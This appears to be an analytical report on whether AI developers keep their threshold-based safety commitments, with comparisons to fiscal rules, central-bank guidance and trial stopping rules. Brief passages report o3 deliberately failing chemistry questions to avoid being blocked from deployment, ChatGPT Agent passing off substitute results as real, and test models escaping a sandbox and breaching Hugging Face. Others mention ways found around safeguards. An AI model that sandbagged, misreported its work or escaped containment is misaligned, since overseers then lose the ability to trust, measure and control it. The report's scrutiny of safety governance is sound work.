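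From 1998 to 2021, governments complied in just over half of all cases, counting each rule separately for each country and year. Some of these scores are hypothetical, because they apply rules to years before the rules existed. Compliance was two-thirds or higher in Sweden and Denmark, and a third or lower in France and Italy. It averaged 33 percent among countries with very high debts, where the rules required the most, and 67 percent among those with low debts.

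They also changed the rules. In November 2003 the member states' finance ministers refused to step up proceedings against Germany and France over their deficits, and a reform followed in 2005. A 2024 reform changed how quickly countries must reduce their debts. Under the old rule in the European Fiscal Board's tracker, a country with debt of 120 percent of GDP had to remove a twentieth of the excess over 60 percent each year, or 3 percentage points. From 2025 the same country has to cut its debt by only 1 point a year.

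The new system may not do much better. Its main rule is a spending limit for each country. In a survey for the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026), just over a quarter of national budget watchdogs thought their country was likely to comply fully with its 2026 limit.

A rule that governments break half the time may still influence what they do. When a government is over a limit, its figures tend to move back towards the limit afterwards, although economic recoveries may account for some of this movement.

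### The Bank of England's 7 percent

In August 2013 the Bank of England said it intended to keep its interest rate at 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. Unemployment had been around 8 percent since 2009, and the Bank wanted to reassure households and businesses that borrowing would not become more expensive as soon as the economy improved. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) listed three "knockouts" that would cancel the guidance early: an inflation forecast of 2.5 percent or more, a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay under control, and a serious threat to financial stability.

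The Bank expected the guidance to last for some time. According to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), unemployment was as likely to reach 7 percent after the forecast period ended, in about three years, as before then. But unemployment fell below 7 percent in February 2014, about six months after the Bank gave the guidance, and the guidance then stopped applying, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014).

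The Bank of England did not raise interest rates. Its *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) replaced the unemployment figure with a broader assessment of spare capacity, meaning how much more the economy could produce with its existing workers and equipment. The Bank put spare capacity at 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP and planned to use it up over the next two to three years before inflation became a problem. Anyone could look up the unemployment rate, but the public now had to rely much more on the Bank's judgement, because spare capacity can only be estimated and the Bank called such estimates uncertain.

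Johnstone (2014), in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*, reported that analysts warned the policy had become confusing. Buckley, in *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*, thought the Bank had given up a conditional commitment and gone back to weighing all economic news as it came in.

The Bank had a good defence. It had described the figure from the start as "a 'threshold', not a 'trigger'", and explained that reaching it would lead the committee to reconsider interest rates, but not necessarily to raise them. Its only promise was about what it would do while unemployment stayed above 7 percent, and it kept that promise. It also had economic reasons to wait, because inflation had fallen back to the 2 percent target and its staff now thought that unemployment could settle at a lower rate than they had previously estimated.

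The Bank had given people a guide for predicting its decisions, and redefined it when it stopped being informative much sooner than the Bank expected, so it would be unfair to call this a broken promise. Similarly, a developer that promises only a reassessment at a capability threshold could keep that promise without changing any of its safeguards.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers often decide in advance when they would end a trial early. They may stop because a treatment is harming patients, because it clearly works, or because the trial has little chance of showing a benefit (futility). In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee examines the results as they come in, while the people running the trial don't see them.

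*Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the plan for a trial in patients with advanced bowel cancer, shows how specific these rules can be. After the first 80 patients, the trial ends if fewer than half of those in the experimental group have had the complete operation, or if major complications are at least 20 percent higher than in the control group. A surgeon, a cancer doctor and a statistician, all independent of the sponsor, review the figures. The trial's leaders make the final decision, but they must tell an ethics committee if they reject the reviewers' advice.

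Such committees do intervene. In May 2022, the monitoring committee for RECOVERY, a large trial of Covid-19 treatments, recommended that researchers stop recruiting patients who needed no oxygen or only simple oxygen to test higher doses of corticosteroids, because it was worried about their safety. It encouraged the researchers to keep recruiting patients who needed a ventilator to help them breathe, and they did so until March 2024, according to *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*.

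Stopping early is also common when researchers plan for it. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* reviewed 68 published trials with planned interim checks and found that 46 had stopped early. This suggests a better record than climate targets or deficit limits have, but the evidence is indirect because the review doesn't show how many trials reached a stopping point and carried on. Of the 46, 28 stopped for futility and 10 because the treatment worked. Ending a futile trial saves money and early success is welcome, so most of these decisions were easier than holding back a profitable product.

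Most trials have weaker arrangements. *An analysis of protocols and publications* (Stegert, Kasenda and colleagues, 2016) examined 894 trial plans from 2000 to 2003. Only 17 percent contained a stopping rule and about 29 percent provided for a monitoring committee, and most of the trials that ended early did so for other reasons. Medical researchers can also let a commitment lapse without saying so. A related study of 1,017 trials found that researchers had abandoned a quarter of them, most often because they could not recruit enough patients, and had told the ethics committee in only 38 percent of those cases (reported in Medical Xpress, 2014).

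The precise formula may matter less than who applies it. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that 58 percent of trials stopped for futility had no formal rule for doing so, yet the decision to stop was probably reasonable in most cases. Even formal limits are often optional. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial plans, includes an example in which researchers may continue after crossing the futility limit. Under the guideline, every plan should state who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision.

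Members of a trial's monitoring committee have nothing to gain from continuing the trial, and they see the results before anyone with a stake in it can explain them away. In some trials, the leaders must also report any decision to overrule the committee. A company with a climate target, by contrast, usually measures its own progress, decides what to publish and can delete the target. AI developers are mostly in the same position.

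### Why famous failures are a poor guide

Cases where a rule failed are easier to find than cases where an organisation followed it, because few people write about the latter. The American deficit law and the Bank of England's guidance are well known partly because they ran into trouble. Stefan Müller, a political scientist, analysed almost 500,000 newspaper statements about election promises in four countries. He found that newspapers reported between 1.5 and 2 times as much about broken promises as about fulfilled ones, so anyone who judged politicians by their press coverage would think them less reliable than they are.

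For corporate climate targets, press coverage was misleading in the opposite direction, making companies look more reliable than they were. The media reported 48 successes and 3 failures, but none of the 320 targets that disappeared.

Both problems can be avoided by choosing a group of promises before knowing how they turned out, and then counting all of them. The climate study and the European tracker do this, and their success rates are about 61 percent and just over 50 percent. But both averages include organisations that could comply easily. The 33 percent rate among Europe's most indebted countries is probably closer to what to expect when a rule is hard to follow, although a national budget depends on recessions and elections in ways that a company's decision to release a model does not.

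## How AI developers word their conditions, and where the wording gives way

The Bank of England tied its commitment to the unemployment rate, which anyone could look up. Nobody publishes a similar figure for how dangerous an AI model is, so a developer has to describe the danger in words or choose a measurable proxy for it. That choice determines what evidence could show that a model has met the condition, and how much room there is to dispute whether it has.

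### Four kinds of condition

Many conditions describe an ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can rate High for cybersecurity by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Testers could check this by running a model against a copy of a well-defended network and seeing whether it completes an attack without human help, provided they first agreed on what "reasonably hardened" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, raised the separate concern that a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work.

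Other conditions compare the help a model gives with what people could get elsewhere. OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date keeps the bar from rising as newer models come out. A randomised trial could test this by giving one group of novices the model and another only 2021 tools for a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of novices must benefit, and the 2025 commentary points out that it could be 0.01 percent or all of them. Small effects are also hard to detect. If the model raised the success rate from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, researchers would need roughly 770 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of finding the difference.

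A condition based on a test score leaves less room for dispute. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that "lies more than 50% of the time" on MASK, a test of honesty. Running MASK shows whether a model is over that limit, though how often it lies on the test may not be a good guide to how dangerous it is.

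The remaining kind of condition is an effect already visible in the world. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes such a condition, which is met by a model "causing a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. A dated record of successive models could show whether this had happened, if people agreed on what a generation is. But by the time such a condition is met, some of what the commitment is meant to control has already happened.

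### OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement

AI self-improvement means using AI models to speed up the research that produces better AI models. OpenAI worries that new abilities could then appear faster than people can check them. The possibility is no longer remote. In November 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its own researchers use coding agents (Willison, 2026).

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which the framework does not define further. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If either indicator is met, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

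*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lagging indicator would be met far too late. If "several months" means six, research at five times the 2024 pace would produce 30 months' worth of progress before the condition was met. The post puts the total at about three years. OpenAI's example of a sped-up generation takes four weeks, so six months would contain more than six improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3.

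| Required speed-up | How long it must last | Progress by then, at the 2024 pace | Steps the size of o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 3 months | 15 months | About 3 |
| Fivefold | 6 months | 30 months | About 6.5 |
| Twofold | 6 months | 12 months | About 2.6 |

The table leaves out progress made while research is accelerating to the required speed. It includes a twofold speed-up because the post contrasts OpenAI's figure with the twofold one Anthropic has used. It also assumes the speed-up stops at fivefold, whereas the post's author expects it to rise quickly to tenfold or twentyfold.

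According to the same post, nobody could measure the speed-up well enough. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly the methods for training models become more efficient, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the 2024 pace and the new pace were each that uncertain, with independent errors, a measured fivefold speed-up could really be anything from about 2.2-fold to 11-fold. OpenAI could probably tell that research had accelerated, but would struggle to tell when the speed-up had passed fivefold. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* listed metrics for recursive self-improvement among the tools that "do not yet exist".

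None of the few comments under the LessWrong post defended the threshold, and one argued for stopping immediately instead. The best reply to the post is that OpenAI has not promised to do nothing for three years, because its framework also requires earlier action. OpenAI must add safeguards during development for models that it only forecasts will reach Critical. It must also tighten security at the lower High threshold, which a model reaches when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career research engineer. The leading indicator could also be met first.

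But each of these earlier responses depends on OpenAI's judgement, and only the leading indicator would trigger the promised halt. The post dismisses that indicator because it would apply only once a model outdid the best human researchers. I think the criticism is right about the lagging indicator but overstated about the framework as a whole.

As a replacement, the post proposes a number that an outside body would check. OpenAI would halt when a model's time horizon on METR's tests reached two months, meaning it succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The author chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper for a leading conference, but admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

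### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In November 2025, OpenAI predicted in the system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (the safety report that accompanies the model) that its models would cross its High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and, as a precaution, treated it as High. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold.

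The High rating required OpenAI to limit misuse, so it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and asked people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work, before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI's own staff.

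OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored internal use after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on its misalignment safeguards. In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

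The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and thereby violating SB 53, a California law that had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

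Four passages in the framework bear on who was right.

| Passage | What it contains | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | Describes a model defeating OpenAI's controls in conjunction "with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's |
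| Entry for long-range autonomy | Requires a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked area | OpenAI's, if the entry covers only autonomous models |
| Ways to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient | Accepts "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one argument | The critics' |

OpenAI can also point out that the framework calls its safeguards "guidelines" and tells staff to choose them by first working out how a risk could arise. A safeguard against a risk that requires autonomy is pointless for a model that can't act autonomously.

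The critics' reading is still better, mainly because of the last passage in the table. If the duty applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI would have had no reason to list a lack of autonomy as a way of fulfilling it. The more natural interpretation is that every High cyber model in large-scale internal use needs the safeguards, and that OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing that the model cannot act autonomously. The framework lists tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence needed to show this. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests of this kind and had relied on substitutes.

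The April 2025 commentary supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous, though. Its author, who called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", had already said it was "not clear" whether the safeguards also depended on autonomy. But this also means that the problem had been public for ten months.

OpenAI's position is weak even on its own reading of the condition. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a company unable to rule out High autonomy should treat the model as having it, as OpenAI had done for hacking. Autonomy and hacking also overlap. In its definition of long-range autonomy, OpenAI includes the example of a cyberattack carried out without human direction, and it had just said it could not rule out that the model could automate attacks end to end.

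The test results were mixed. OpenAI reported "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular, and OpenAI's experts judged that it had not shown long-range autonomy.

This case fits two of the report's outcome categories. The commitment took effect in part, because OpenAI put the misuse safeguards in place, and the condition for the remaining safeguards is disputed. The disagreement also continued beyond this model. In March, OpenAI applied its High cyber measures to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that critics raised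 the same missing safeguard in July, during a dispute over the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

### Precise conditions and loose ones

Anthropic also had trouble with loosely worded conditions. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models' capability in biology, the subject of its precautionary declaration in May 2025, remained unsettled even though the models now passed most of the quick tests. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported still gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

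This ambiguity undermined one of the policy's purposes. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic could adopt safeguards without being sure that a model had crossed a threshold, but this uncertainty was a weak argument for requiring them of others.

Loose wording also lets a developer reach the answer it wants. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under Anthropic's old policy, although he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

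In its framework, Google promises new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the evaluations for Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that Google had carried out further tests. There was no agreed figure for a "material" increase that outsiders could hold Google to.

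Numerical limits help, but they can still leave room for dispute about which models they cover. A week after publishing its 50 percent limit on MASK, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. That may be a coincidence, but a developer that trained a model until it just passed would get the same result, and readers can't tell from the score alone which happened.

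Precise conditions also go out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI replaced some of its hacking challenges because they had become trivial or failed to test meaningful skills, and it added harder network scenarios with three later releases. If it had written the early 2025 tests into its framework, models that posed little danger might have met the condition. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam* argues more generally that there is a very large gap between scoring very well on benchmarks and posing enough risk to justify a red line.

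OpenAI's solution is to put the ability in the framework and keep the test scores outside it, where staff can update them. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. This worked reasonably well for GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability. Once the model had passed all three tests, OpenAI no longer had grounds for calling it safe and accepted the misuse safeguards.

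It failed for autonomy because OpenAI had no comparable test, and the lack of evidence counted in the company's favour. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had moved long-range autonomy from the abilities it tracks to those it is still researching. Mowshowitz said in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he strongly disliked this change. If a safeguard depends on an ability that nobody can yet measure, a developer could close the gap by committing to treat the model as having that ability until a test shows otherwise.

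Such a default would sometimes impose safeguards on harmless models. It could also discourage developers from mentioning abilities they can't measure. Mowshowitz, who believes OpenAI broke its commitment, concedes that enforcing SB 53 here would punish the company for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. A developer with a vaguer framework could have done the same thing without breaking a commitment.

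## How developers decide whether a model has reached a threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy already required the stricter ASL-3 protections by default, unless the company had established that a new model was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic couldn't establish that, so it applied the protections. Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, although its framework contained no such default. These are the two clearest early cases of precautionary declarations by developers, and both resulted from internal testing and sign-off.

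### From the first test to the signature

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, along with any update or new feature that could plausibly take a model over a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. Before release, staff run automated tests. For each one, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. It tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous even before release.

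Anthropic originally tested its models at least every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, using the extra time to draw out more of the model's ability. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Since February 2026 its policy has also called for it to publish a risk report every three to six months.

Testers try to find the most a model can do, which may be well beyond what it does when asked directly. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software. If it plans to publish the model's weights, it should also retrain the model as an attacker might. It still treats the result as a minimum, because someone may later find a better technique. This testing is easy to do badly, and Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such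 as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and deeper tests, such as laboratory studies. It considers the scores but isn't bound by them. It also reviews a second report, on safeguards, and then advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, who makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board can reverse the decision.

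At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The board could presumably overrule them, since the chief executive answers to it. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, though neither power is a veto. Anthropic (2025) had already tried such a review, asking METR and an internal team to assess its report on the danger of Claude Opus 4 acting against its developer's intentions.

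Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned the approval of response plans to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. It did not specify who could overrule the councils.

Each of the three companies can normally conclude that a model is below a threshold without an outsider's agreement. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares in that decision and also runs the business that would lose money from a delay.

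### Why the tests rarely settle the question

Directly testing a threshold such as "a novice could build a weapon with this model's help" would be too dangerous, so developers use substitute tests, which become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments. Every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40 percent, including GPT-4o, released the year before. OpenAI had never rated GPT-4o High in biology, so beating the human average on this test no longer helped to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

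A test can also be contaminated, meaning that the model has seen the answers or can look them up. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 43 percent on questions about faulty laboratory protocols when it could browse the web, compared with 42 percent for the median expert. After OpenAI did more to remove contamination, o3's score fell below the median expert's.

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported an experiment in which o3 deliberately got chemistry questions wrong after reading that a high score would keep it from being deployed. OpenAI's framework requires staff to find a way of testing that overcomes such behaviour or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability, but this helps only if staff notice the behaviour.

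Short testing windows make these problems worse. For ChatGPT Agent, two virologists from the biosecurity group SecureBio spent about ten hours probing the model for dangerous knowledge. The product apparently changed during two of SecureBio's other tests. It stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores dropped below o3's. With more time, SecureBio could have repeated the tests on a working version. A British government institute found seven general ways to bypass early versions of the safeguards. OpenAI patched all seven but had not yet sent the updated system back for further testing when it published its results at launch.

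Better tests would not remove the need for judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so Anthropic carried out part of the response without declaring that the condition had been met.

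The frameworks contain little that outsiders can use to check these judgements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests. OpenAI describes them when it releases a model, after it has decided what the results mean.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was below the weapons threshold but had improved on some related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to its next frontier model whether or not tests showed that the model needed them. Anthropic expected to need practice with the safeguards and wanted to be ready before they became compulsory.

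Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The condition was that the model could significantly help someone with a basic science education make a weapon, and these results did not prove that it could. Anthropic assessed its models separately, and released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the ordinary protections because its improvement was more modest.

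The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It reported using more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which makes a file as large as a model's weights harder to steal unnoticed.

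Anthropic has not published what the protections cost. It described the extra computing as "moderate" and expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests. In February 2026, it said the costs to the company had been reasonable. The protections started with the launch, and the announcement mentions no delay. This commitment took effect as written, except that Anthropic had narrowed the security standard earlier in the month of the launch.

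### ChatGPT Agent and the High rating

ChatGPT Agent can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI launched it on 17 July 2025 as its first product with a High rating for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the test results were mixed.

| Test | Result for ChatGPT Agent |
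|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | No better than earlier models |
| Faults in laboratory protocols | Best score so far, but below the median expert |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | Above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below 80%, the experts' consensus score |
| Ten hard questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
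| Simulated acquisition of a pathogen | Partly successful |
| Use of biological design software | Failed to run it, then passed off substitute results as real |

OpenAI based its decision on accumulated small gains. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and recent improvements that each looked minor could together have taken the model across it. I find this the most persuasive part of its reasoning, because a developer that compared each new model only with the previous one might never see a gain large enough to declare that the threshold had been reached.

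The condition concerns novices, and OpenAI ran a study with people who had no background in biology. Participants answered long written questions about producing two biological agents, with or without ChatGPT Agent. For the first biological agent, average scores were 50.5 percent with the model and 44.7 percent without it. For the second, they were 36.9 percent with the model and 37.8 percent without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect (d = 0.6) and did not find one. If I treat the groups as independent, the results for the first biological agent are compatible with the model changing the average score by anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15.

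However, the participants seem to have used a version of the product with its safeguards on. The study was therefore evidence about whether the safeguards worked. It couldn't show how much the model would help a novice who got past them, which is what the threshold is about.

The High rating required OpenAI to protect the product against misuse. It trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on research that could be used for harm. One automated system scanned all of the product's traffic for conversations about biology, and a second checked those for dangerous content. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with weapons, and planned to report extreme cases to the police.

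These measures inconvenienced some legitimate users. On deliberately difficult examples, the second system caught about 84 percent of the dangerous material, but about 35 percent of what it flagged was harmless. Trusted biologists had no way around the restrictions at launch because OpenAI was still building a programme to give them fuller access. OpenAI, which had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year, gave no figure for the cost of the measures and reported no delay to the launch.

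NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence. The praise is fair, since OpenAI could have used the same mixed results to argue that the model was still below the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds, and in spring 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for helping with cyberattacks. Google's model card reported that the model had not reached the threshold itself but that a later version might within months. The company therefore sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place.

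People could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google published this result. An alert level is not meant to stop a release, so the company broke no promise by continuing to offer the model. Like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, the alert is evidence only about detection.

### Responses that were ready in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI had their safeguards ready when they made their declarations, so they could keep their promises without delaying their launches. In terms of the keep-or-break test described earlier, they had little to lose by keeping them beyond running costs and some annoyed customers. Almost any penalty for breaking a promise is then enough to make keeping it the better choice, almost regardless of what rivals are doing. These two cases are good evidence that developers carry out responses when they lose little at the time, but weak evidence about whether they would do so if it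 meant losing months of sales.

OpenAI's later decisions support this reading. Once the biological safeguards existed, rating the next model High placed little extra burden on the company. OpenAI made the same precautionary declaration for GPT-5 the following month, in almost the same words. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating an update to the default models in ChatGPT as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

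The GPT-5.3-Codex launch fits the same pattern. OpenAI activated the misuse safeguards it had ready and interpreted its rule as not requiring the misalignment safeguards it lacked. This is consistent with readiness having determined which safeguards OpenAI applied, but one case can't show that it did.

These responses took a lot of work. The companies built classifiers, hired biosecurity experts and secured the weights before they knew they would need to. Anthropic, like Karnofsky, credits its policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, and on that view the easy launch was a sign of success. I think this is largely correct. But it means the promise worked by encouraging preparation, which is possible only when a company knows how to build the safeguard and can afford it. At higher levels of danger, a company may lack the knowledge or the money.

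A better test is a case in which the safeguards were not ready. In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model by several weeks while it strengthened protections, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). So a developer will sometimes accept a delay of weeks, which the 2025 cases could not show, but such a delay is still far from an open-ended halt.

### Declaring too early and too late

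A developer that declares a threshold too early pays for safeguards it doesn't need and hinders legitimate users, including vaccine researchers. If it rates every new model High, outsiders may also struggle to tell which ones are dangerous. But these mistakes are mostly reversible. For example, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

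Declaring too late that a model has reached a threshold can do permanent damage. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied or recall weights that have been stolen or published.

Let $q$ be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, $C$ the loss from declaring when it hasn't, and $L$ the loss from failing to declare when it has. Declaring has an expected loss of $(1-q)C$, and not declaring has an expected loss of $qL$. A developer that wants the smaller loss should therefore declare when

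$$q > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

The table applies this to invented numbers. In the lower two rows, the company gives harm to outsiders half its proper weight.

| Response | $C$ | $L$ | Declare if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are ready | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A long delay | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Safeguards that are ready, harm half-weighted | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| A long delay, harm half-weighted | 20 | 10 | 67% |

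Suppose the tests suggest a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A company with its safeguards ready should declare that the model has crossed it, even if the company undervalues the harm to other people. A company facing a long delay would not, and it could reasonably call the same results inconclusive. The precautionary declarations of 2025 therefore don't show that developers will be as cautious when a declaration would mean a long delay.

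Demanding stronger evidence before taking a more expensive step is partly rational, but a company can hide this higher standard from outsiders by applying it when judging what its model can do. It could prevent this by publishing in advance the probability at which it will declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and by having people with no stake in the launch estimate that probability. If the company then decided that a delay was too expensive, it would have to say so openly.

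## What OpenAI did when a model reached its highest threshold

In the 2025 cases, developers could declare that a model had reached a threshold without delaying its launch because their safeguards were ready. OpenAI's safeguards were not ready in the summer of 2026, when it came to believe that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework and the one that calls for a halt. This is the most direct test of an if-then commitment so far.

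### The condition and the promise to halt

Under the April 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened (well-defended) targets when given only a general goal.

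If a model can do either, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Other passages also require OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while a Critical model is in development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had a narrower condition and a stricter response.

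| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day condition | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in many hardened critical systems |
| New kinds of attack | Same as 2025 | Same as 2023 |
| What allows development to continue | Safeguards in place that bring the risk down to High | A specified standard, plus safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Work that makes the model safer | Exempt from the restriction | No exemption in the halt clause |

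In 2023, OpenAI also worked through an example much like Astra. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach Critical for cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model until safeguards are in place, and a qualified outside auditor, if one is available, confirms that they work before the model reaches Critical.

The main change in 2025 was that OpenAI's commitment called for standards to be "specified" instead of safeguards to be "in place". A company can specify a standard by writing a document, but putting safeguards in place may take months of engineering.

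### From the Hugging Face breach to the release

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the events began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models other than Astra. The models escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
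|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face during testing |
| After the breach | OpenAI stops some research runs at once and pauses some training for two weeks |
| 25 July | Outside experts suggest that a model has already reached Critical |
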